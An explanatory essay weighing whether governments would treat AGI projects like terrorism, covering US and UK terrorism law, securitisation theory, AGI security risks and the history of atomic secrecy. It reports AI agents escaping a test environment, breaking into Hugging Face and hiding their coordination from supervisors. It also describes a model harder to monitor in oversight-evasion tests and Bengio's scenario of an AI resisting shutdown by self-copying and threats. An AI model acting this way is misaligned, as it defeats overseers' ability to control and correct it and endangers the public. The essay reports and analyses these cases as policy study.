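# Would governments treat attempts to build artificial general intelligence as a security threat comparable to terrorism?

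## What would it mean to treat an AGI project like terrorism?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Not everyone accepts these definitions, and politicians often use "superintelligence" more loosely. When US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill against superintelligence in September 2026, he meant "an artificial mind smarter than any human" and able to operate beyond human control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A machine only slightly smarter than the smartest person could meet that description.

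A few companies do most of the work of building AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced new or updated models within days of one another in early September 2026, and Chinese companies compete with them. The companies and state bodies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Training takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, at a site in Texas for its model GPT-6 Astra. A government can reach the site and employees of a project that large.

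Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. At Astra's release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI and suggested that Astra might mark its arrival. He also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that the term had become marketing.

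Astra can lay out a printed circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "critical" on its own cybersecurity scale, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried added that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. In July, the company had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

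There was no law against building AGI. If one had come into force that week, it would have applied either to a product about to go on sale to ChatGPT subscribers or to nothing, depending on who interpreted its definition of AGI. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that the US government's review of models before release was voluntary and that Europe had no pre-release check.

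### How the law defines terrorism

Treating an AGI project "like terrorism" could mean charging its builders as terrorists under existing law, or using measures as harsh as those used on terrorists under some other name. The legal definitions of terrorism come close to ruling out such a charge, but they have little bearing on how harsh a government's other measures could be.

Congress put its main definitions in section 2331 of the US Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Domestic terrorism there means activities that meet all of these conditions:

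- They involve acts dangerous to human life that violate federal or state criminal law.
- They appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect government conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.
- They occur primarily within the United States.

The definition of international terrorism has the same test of purpose. It covers "violent acts" as well as acts dangerous to life, and applies to activity that takes place mainly abroad or crosses borders.

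A separate provision, section 2332b(g)(5), defines a "Federal crime of terrorism". The offender must have calculated the offence to influence government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it, and must also have broken one of several dozen listed laws. The list includes laws on biological weapons, the smallpox virus, atomic weapons and certain kinds of damage to computers. If Congress added an AI offence to the list, prosecutors would still have to prove one of those purposes. No federal criminal provision expressly prohibits "domestic terrorism", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2021), so prosecutors charge the underlying violence under other statutes. Halliday and Hanna (2021) therefore place domestic terrorism in a "gray area" of federal criminal law, between international terrorism and crimes that are not terrorism.

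Two other definitions of terrorism in US law cover a wider range of harmful acts but still require an intent to intimidate or coerce. The homeland security definition, as reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, includes acts "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure". The financial sanctions definition, as reproduced by Pocketlaw, includes acts that endanger property as well as life.

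Britain's definition is broader. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Terrorism Act 2000*, terrorism is the use or threat of action that involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or is designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. The person must intend to influence a government or an international governmental organisation, or to intimidate the public, and must act to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Where the action involves firearms or explosives, prosecutors don't have to prove the intent to influence or intimidate. "Influence" is a much weaker word than "coerce", and the Act's official notes confirm that its drafters meant to cover some actions that are not violent in themselves. Neuberger and Judge (2013), in *R v Gul*, a Supreme Court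 judgment on a man who had posted videos of insurgent attacks, called the definition "very far reaching indeed".

### An AGI company against the definitions

A critic could argue that a company endangers human life by training a frontier model nobody can reliably control, even if it does so in a known data centre, sells access to the model and pays lobbyists. That argument fits the British phrase about a serious risk to public safety fairly well. But the American definition also requires a breach of criminal law, and neither Congress nor Parliament has made it a crime to train a large model.

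The case fails because the company lacks the required purpose. It wants revenue and prestige, and perhaps cures for diseases, and any danger to the public is an unwanted by-product. A terrorist needs the danger, because the fear it causes is what moves the government. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a government, but under the British test the dangerous action itself has to serve that aim, and nobody trains a model to frighten ministers into changing the law. A prosecutor might argue that Brockman's talk of a mission shows an "ideological cause", but that would not supply the missing intent. The prosecutor would also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which the Crown in *Gul* offered as the safeguard against so broad a definition.

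The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because something did go wrong. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, Axios reported, and they tried to hide their coordination from the people supervising them. Even if a prosecutor could fit this into the listed offence of damaging computers, it would be a computer crime at most, because the agents were working on an evaluation and neither they nor OpenAI sought to coerce a government.

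A small group could come much closer to meeting a legal definition of terrorism if it built a dangerous system to force governments to surrender power to that system, and said so publicly. Such a group accepts a serious risk to the public, means to influence governments and has an ideology. That might be enough in Britain, but in the United States the group would have to commit some other crime in the process.

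The law could still punish an ordinary company severely. Under section 2332a of the US Code, anyone who uses a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or threatens, attempts or conspires to do so, can face life imprisonment. The text does not require an intent to intimidate. It limits such weapons to explosive and similar destructive devices, toxic chemicals, biological agents and radiation, but a legislature could create a comparable offence for AGI, as nuclear law did for atomic weapons and as some bills on superintelligence now propose.

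Governments have also been willing to stretch the terrorist label itself. In February 2025 the US State Department's *Designation of International Cartels* (2025) put eight drug cartels and gangs on the terrorist lists. Most people would say that cartels kill for money, so a profit motive does not prevent designation. But the department's fact sheet described violence by all eight, including assassinations, kidnappings and the use of drones carrying explosives.

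Britain has also stretched the terrorism label. In mid-2025 the Home Secretary banned Palestine Action, a protest group, partly because of serious property damage. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026, but the Court of Appeal restored it on 15 June, as Jennifer To reported in *UK dispatch* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Court of Appeal overturns Palestine Action proscription ruling* (2026) says the appeal ruling recalibrates the deference owed to the Home Secretary on national security and will shape how courts review such decisions for years. Writing for the civil liberties group Liberty, Tecca (2026) called the ban the first to rest on property damage alone in *What would a good definition of 'terrorism' look like?*. Liberty wants Parliament to replace "influence" with "coerce, compel or subvert" in the legal definition. AGI companies have given ministers no killings or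 property damage to cite, so ministers would have to stretch the word further than they did in either of these cases.

### The powers that come with the label

What makes counter-terrorism exceptional is how early it bites and how far it reaches beyond the people who plant bombs.

A British Home Secretary can ban an organisation by order if she believes that it commits, prepares for, promotes or is otherwise concerned in terrorism. Members then face up to 14 years in prison, as does anyone who invites support for the group or expresses an opinion that favours it while reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it. Wearing its badge in public carries up to six months.

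In the United States, the Secretary of State can designate only foreign groups as terrorist organisations. The group must engage in terrorist activity or terrorism, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), or, the statute adds, have the capability and intent to do so. An American AGI company therefore could not be put on this list. Under section 2339B of the US Code (2017), anyone who knowingly provides "material support or resources" to a listed group faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Support includes training, expert advice and personnel. Supporters need not want an attack to happen; knowing that the group is listed is enough. If a rule like this applied to a foreign AI laboratory, its engineers, consultants and chip suppliers would risk prison along with its directors.

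Terrorism law also covers funding. When the US designates a group, it freezes the group's property within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with it. A bank that finds the group's funds must hold and report them. In Britain, it is an offence to give money with "reasonable cause to suspect" that someone may use it for terrorism. A person who comes across such funding at work and fails to tell the police can be sent to prison for up to five years.

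Other offences apply before any attack has happened. The Crown Prosecution Service lists weapons training, possessing an article for terrorist purposes, encouraging terrorism and attending a place used for terrorist training. The Terrorism Act 2006 also makes preparing for terrorism a crime in itself. British police can arrest terrorist suspects without a warrant, and officers at ports have powers to detain, question and confiscate that Neuberger and Judge described as very wide.

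In the United States, surveillance rules depend heavily on whether a threat is foreign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special court approve wiretaps on agents of foreign powers, a term that covers international terrorist groups, while investigators need an ordinary criminal warrant to wiretap a purely domestic group.

Military force is the most extreme measure. A terrorist designation does not by itself authorise a strike, but it changes what leaders feel able to discuss. When President Trump was asked in January 2025 whether he might send special forces into Mexico against the cartels, he said it "could happen", according to Mexico News Daily's *US adds 6 Mexican cartels to list of foreign terrorist organizations*.

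The international duties date from 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373* (2001). The resolution is binding. It requires every state to criminalise the funding of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay, deny them safe haven and punish terrorist acts as serious crimes. It also set up a committee to monitor compliance and gave governments 90 days to report. Its preamble reaffirms the right of self-defence. The resolution does not define terrorism, which leaves each government some room to decide whom the duties cover. An equivalent for AGI would oblige all states to shut down prohibited projects on their territory, even if they did not share the fear behind the order.

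### How something becomes a security threat

Legal definitions cannot explain why governments use such powers in one case but leave an equally dangerous activity to ordinary regulators in another. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an explanation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory of securitisation, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with standing presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant people agree. They also describe calling something a security threat as a speech act, a statement that performs an action, like making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes this comparison from the 1998 book.

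Applying the theory means identifying who declares the threat, what they say is in danger (the "referent object"), which audience must accept the claim, and what exceptional measures follow. The audience's acceptance matters most. A speaker who declares an existential threat has made only a "securitising move", and leaders can break normal procedures only once the audience accepts the claim, according to E-International Relations. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), also requires a political community to come to share the understanding before it can "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

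Resolution 1373 is a completed example of the process. The Council's members declared terrorism a threat to international peace and security, governments accepted the claim, and binding duties followed. In his announcement, Senator Sanders declared a threat to "the future of humanity" and called for a permanent ban, but the process is unfinished because Congress, the audience that must accept the claim for a federal law, had not passed his bill by December 2026.

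The theory does not help in judging whether a threat is real, and scholars disagree about how much the words achieve by themselves. It also applies poorly to secret action, because a president who orders covert sabotage of a foreign laboratory may need to persuade only a handful of officials, and the public may never learn of it.

### A scale of responses and three kinds of target

"Comparable to terrorism" is too coarse a measure for government responses as different as a licensing rule and an air strike, so the scale below has five steps. Full-strength counter-terrorism covers the third to the fifth.

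| Step | What the government does | Nearest equivalent in counter-terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary regulation | Requires tests, reports or licences; fines and sues | None |
| 2. Security controls | Imposes secrecy, export controls, staff vetting or limits on suppliers | Duties to report suspect funds; checks at ports |
| 3. Criminal ban | Makes the project itself a crime, with prison for those who build or support it | Bans on groups; offences of membership, support and preparation; asset freezes |
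| 4. Covert sabotage | Damages the project secretly, by cyberattack or through an insider | Secret operations against terrorist networks |
| 5. Open force | Sends armed forces to destroy or seize the project | Military action against armed groups abroad |

A compulsory takeover of a company counts as a security control as long as nobody is imprisoned for having built the model. Governments can skip steps and can apply different steps to different builders at the same time.

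The steps a government can take depend on who is building the AGI. Against a domestic company it has regulators, courts and police, so it can enforce even a criminal ban through ordinary law enforcement, and it would have little reason to sabotage a data centre that a judge can order shut. A rival state lies outside its criminal law. Terrorism law offers at most indirect pressure, such as the US law under which Americans who knowingly do business with a government listed as supporting international terrorism can face up to ten years in prison. If export controls and sanctions fail against a rival, the next unilateral step on this scale is sabotage. Existing counter-terrorism powers best fit a small private group without a state behind it or the standing of a large firm, especially if it works in secret and has a cause, but such a group is also the least likely of the three to have 100,000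 GPUs.

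## Why might a state see an AGI project as a danger to itself?

A state can feel threatened by an AGI project even if the builder has broken no law. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that a leading AI company had announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million computer programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The company might only want to rent them out to banks, but programmers that good can also break into other people's software. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, thought such a model could badly upset the balance between cyber attackers and defenders.

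With his colleague Joel Predd, Mitre had sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems:

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
- Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI widely, it might change what wins wars, for example by helping those who search more than those who hide.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach untrained people through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
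- Artificial entities: an AGI might act in the world against its makers' intentions and resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability: the race to AGI might itself start a war, because governments act on what they believe their rivals have.

The list leaves out the danger of a takeover from inside the state. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that whoever controls the first superintelligence might gain enough power to override the rule of law at home as well as the sovereignty of other states.

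### A sudden shift in military power

The military fear starts with AI that can do AI research. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, and Bengio notes that the developer could then run enough copies of it to equal hundreds of thousands of researchers. Those copies would help build a better model, whose copies would be better researchers. Some experts think this loop could turn AGI into superintelligence within months or a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the loop may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

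A small lead could then grow into a huge one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The leader would put its AI to work on weapons and industry, and past some point nobody else could catch up. Writers on the subject call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals.

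Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build AGI. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he illustrated the danger by imagining a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a competent security official would probably tell the head of state that it was the most serious threat in a century, if not ever.

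So far, nuclear weapons have let weak states protect themselves from much stronger ones. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Gaining a decisive advantage over such a state requires a way around its nuclear weapons, which Aschenbrenner claimed AGI would provide.

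AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them all at once, by disabling the systems leaders use to order a launch, or by running a missile defence that stops whatever survives. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, analysts of AI and nuclear strategy, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if AI does undermine deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could remove the near-certainty of retaliation that has deterred nuclear attacks since the late 1950s.

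*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The field would make a century of progress by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

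### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon thinks a well-prepared nuclear power would be hard to disarm. An attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as intended in an operation nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a successful cyberattack on those systems would probably wear off, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

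Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because smugglers could carry small bombs into a city and underwater drones could carry them into a port. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences. Fearon also mentions a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being detected at sea could keep them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

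The dispute is largely about whether intelligence can make up for being unable to test a first strike. Pruet and colleagues argue from the history of deep learning that, with enough computing power and data, it will solve any problem on which success can be measured. Rapid progress in detecting submarines is therefore plausible, because a navy can practise and measure its results. But it can't measure its success at destroying an entire arsenal until it tries, so a leader who is told that the odds are 95 per cent has no way to check the figure. Fearon has the stronger argument where the arsenal is large and its owner has time to adapt, but he is less convincing about a small arsenal whose owner falls behind quickly. He also accepts that even modest gains in the ability to strike first could set off a dangerous arms race.

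Governments may act before anyone settles the question. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technical facts are. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so leaders may well believe different things. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), if leaders come to think AI favours the attacker, each side will fear that waiting gives the other the advantage. That fear creates a motive for preventive attack, the use of force to stop a future shift in power.

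### AI as an ordinary technology

Apart from the nuclear question, a lead in AI gives a state military power only if the state can turn that lead into working forces. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that building applications is slower than improving AI methods, and that getting people to adopt those applications is slower still. On this view, a model can improve enormously in a year while the organisations using it hardly change.

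Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the armed services assimilate it. He compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon notes that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions before anyone can fight with it. Mitre, who also talks about wonder weapons, agrees that militaries have historically gained more from adopting a technology than from inventing it first.

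Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that any lead would last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI and expect rival states to match the best models within months.

Aschenbrenner was also talking about a lead of months. The two camps disagree less about the size of the lead than about how much it matters. A few months could cover what used to take years if AI speeds up AI research, but would be only a short delay if progress has speed limits. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects both the speed limits and the claim that AI will spread slowly.

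Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption is least reassuring about cyberattacks, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for a bureaucracy to reorganise itself. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models are now tools of national strategic importance. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that for years free software has been better than people at finding certain flaws, and that defenders learned to use it. They still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk while defenders adapt.

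### Loss of control

A builder that cannot control its own system endangers every state, including the one it works in. In a scenario Bengio describes, someone gives a capable system a long-term goal. The system can hardly achieve that goal if people switch it off, so it acts to keep itself running. When its operators see the danger and try to shut it down, it copies itself onto poorly protected computers around the world and uses cyberattacks, persuasion or threats to hold people off. Once robots can make what it needs, it no longer depends on people and might wipe them out, for instance with a new virus.

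A careless laboratory could endanger a state without anyone intending harm, and a military or commercial race makes carelessness more likely. The danger is much the same whichever country the laboratory is in. Mitre advised the US government to plan for a loss of control as well as for a Chinese lead.

Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. The worry is therefore common among specialists, though that doesn't make it correct. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project also disputes this, arguing that control is not enough if the system's own goals are wrong. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason not to be too confident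 about control, but Bengio's scenario requires systems that can survive a determined effort to turn them off.

### Weapons for small groups

Fearon worries most about small groups. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try it. States have reasons to hold back, because their enemies might retaliate and the disease might infect their own population. A small group that wants mass death, or doesn't expect to survive, has much less to lose. Fearon also worries about chemical and radiological weapons, and about propaganda campaigns that leave a society too distrustful to act together.

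Sceptics answer that an attacker needs not only instructions but also materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to add defences at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but he thinks that advances in related fields are making the practical work easier and that AI agents may take over some of it. They disagree about how much of the difficulty remains once expert advice is easy to get.

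### A coup at home

Plotters need many people's help to seize a government today. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. Fearon cites a 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this help. A head of state or general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly design systems to keep obeying him after the army buys them, including those that control robots and drones. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan and hack better than everyone else.

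Bengio similarly argues that democracy has depended on no single person being able to easily defeat a majority that can communicate and organise, and that a superintelligence could change this.

The coup argument assumes that AI will take over the work of soldiers and officials. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, that would take many years, and courts and legislatures would see it happening, though hidden loyalties would be harder to detect. Government control of a project wouldn't remove the danger, because some of the people who might attempt a coup already run the government. Fearon doubts that anyone should race for godlike powers, since no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own leaders with them.

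### Rival power, factory owner or terrorist?

How a government sees an AGI developer will depend partly on which threat it fears most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, divides the threats to a state into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems.

AGI's potential military use makes its builder look like a rival power. A state would get little reassurance from knowing that a foreign company only wants to sell software, because that company's government could still seize or borrow the technology. A domestic company that seemed able to overpower the state would also look like a rival power, but the state could use its police against it.

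A builder that might lose control of its system looks more like the owner of a badly run chemical plant. The owner wants profit, the neighbours bear the risk, and the usual remedy is an inspector with the power to close the site. But an AGI accident could be far larger. A fine after the event is no use if the accident kills everyone, so a government that takes Bengio's scenario seriously has reason to go beyond ordinary factory law, even though it is dealing with negligence.

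The comparison to terrorism fits best when the danger is that AGI could help people make weapons, but even then it applies mostly to the customer using the model. A company whose model helps someone make a pathogen is closer to a supplier that sold dangerous chemicals without asking questions. Groups that develop or steal a system to attack people, or deliberately set one loose for a cause, are more like terrorists themselves. Bengio notes that some groups openly want superintelligence to replace humanity as the dominant species.

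## How did building an atomic bomb become a state secret and a crime?

Anyone who builds an atomic bomb in the United States without the government's authority now faces at least 25 years in prison. No such law existed when chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Physicists were the first to ask for secrecy. After the discovery, the US government took almost three years to treat the bomb as urgent and almost eight to pass a law about it.

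### Secrecy without the state

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began to worry about atomic bombs in 1933. He realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike other atoms and start a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, as Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

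Fission made a chain reaction plausible, because a splitting uranium nucleus might release neutrons that could split other nuclei. In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume that the reaction would work.

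By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons. That same week, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. Szilard's friends then persuaded leading physicists in Britain, a competing laboratory in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal to support the delay. Under the plan, physicists would still submit their papers to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would hold them back.

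The plan depended on Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, but Joliot refused to take part. He disliked secrecy on principle and feared losing research money if others published first. The request had also come from two refugees with little standing, and a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have persuaded him. An inaccurate news release made him think the Americans had already published the important results. On 22 April 1939 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

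American officials showed little interest. Szilard needed about $35,000 worth of graphite and uranium for a chain reaction, and both the Army and the Navy turned him down, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. Roosevelt received the letter on 11 October 1939, about six weeks into the war in Europe, and set up a committee that provided limited funds. Szilard pressed the committee about secrecy, but the only response came in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

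The officials' indifference is easier to understand given that the physicists Joliot, Fermi and Bohr all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. Physicists who imagined a uranium bomb in 1939 pictured tons of natural uranium. Nobody had seriously considered separating a useful amount of uranium-235, the rare form that makes a good explosive, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium.

So the physicists censored themselves. In June 1940, as France fell, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, and no government body took part. Szilard and a senior colleague had already persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists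 got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

### The government decides to have a bomb

British research gave officials a better reason to act. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, worked out that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. Britain started the first organised bomb programme, and its findings reached Washington in 1941. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the start of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, to October 1941. Its backers feared that Germany would build a bomb first, although the German programme never got very far.

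Once officials believed an atomic bomb could be built, they set out to build one and didn't consider a ban. They imposed secrecy to protect their own project, and the Army enforced it far more strictly than Breit had. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, allowed people to discuss only what their own jobs required. Szilard objected. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. A colleague's hasty telegram stopped the letter, but Groves kept Szilard under surveillance. When security officers reported in June 1943 that they were finding nothing, Groves replied that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

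American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 12 August the government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of how it had made the bomb. Smyth credits a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard with the early efforts to keep the work secret and to win government support. Groves backed publication because he wanted a clear boundary between what people could and couldn't discuss, and he thought the book would be of little use to Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

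### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass a special law because the bomb involved natural forces "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. In securitisation terms, he was asking an audience that had just read about Hiroshima to accept exceptional measures. Polls from September 1945 suggest that the public was receptive but confused. About 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

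The Army helped draft the first bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and two senior science administrators told the House of Representatives that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Many of the project's own scientists thought the bill gave the military too much power over research. Some argued that there was no secret to keep, and nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to determine how the bomb worked and publish the answer.

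Truman dropped the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that put civilians in charge. Its first version reflected the scientists' views, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. But in February 1946, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The story, which Groves may have leaked, strengthened support for military control. Congress kept civilian control but tightened the bill, renaming its "dissemination of information" section "control of information".

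Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the fissionable material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it. The government had paid for almost the whole industry during the war, so Congress had very little private property to seize. The Act also stopped most nuclear cooperation with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain therefore built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

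The Act's rules on information were stranger. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. An ordinary military document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. The government reads this to mean that a private citizen who works out a bomb design at home may not share it.

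Most offences under the Act carried up to five years in prison. An offender who meant to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it. In 1969 Congress abolished the death penalty for these offences and raised the five-year maximum to ten.

Secrecy on this scale damaged the government's own planning. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a January 1946 war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, when even its planners did not know how many existed. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. Groves also used his privileged access to convince Truman that the American monopoly would last long, and wartime secrecy rules had stifled scientists who disagreed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

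By 1954 nuclear power looked commercially promising, and President Eisenhower wanted American industry involved. Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could own and run reactors under a licence from the commission. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years and leased it to the companies. Title 42 of the US Code still makes it unlawful to build, own or use a nuclear facility without a licence. A separate section forbids anyone outside the government's own programme to help develop, make or possess an atomic weapon, and no company can get a licence to do so.

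### Two attempts to bind other states

While Congress was still debating the 1946 Act, the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had sent to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). A team that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had drafted an earlier version in which a UN authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant.

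Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and concentrated on penalties. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at a later stage.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. Every state would first renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months, and the veto would stay. He called violations a "crime against humanity" but left each country to set the penalties in its own law. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

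Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with more skilful diplomacy. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to counter a larger Soviet army, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Even with goodwill, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's survival.

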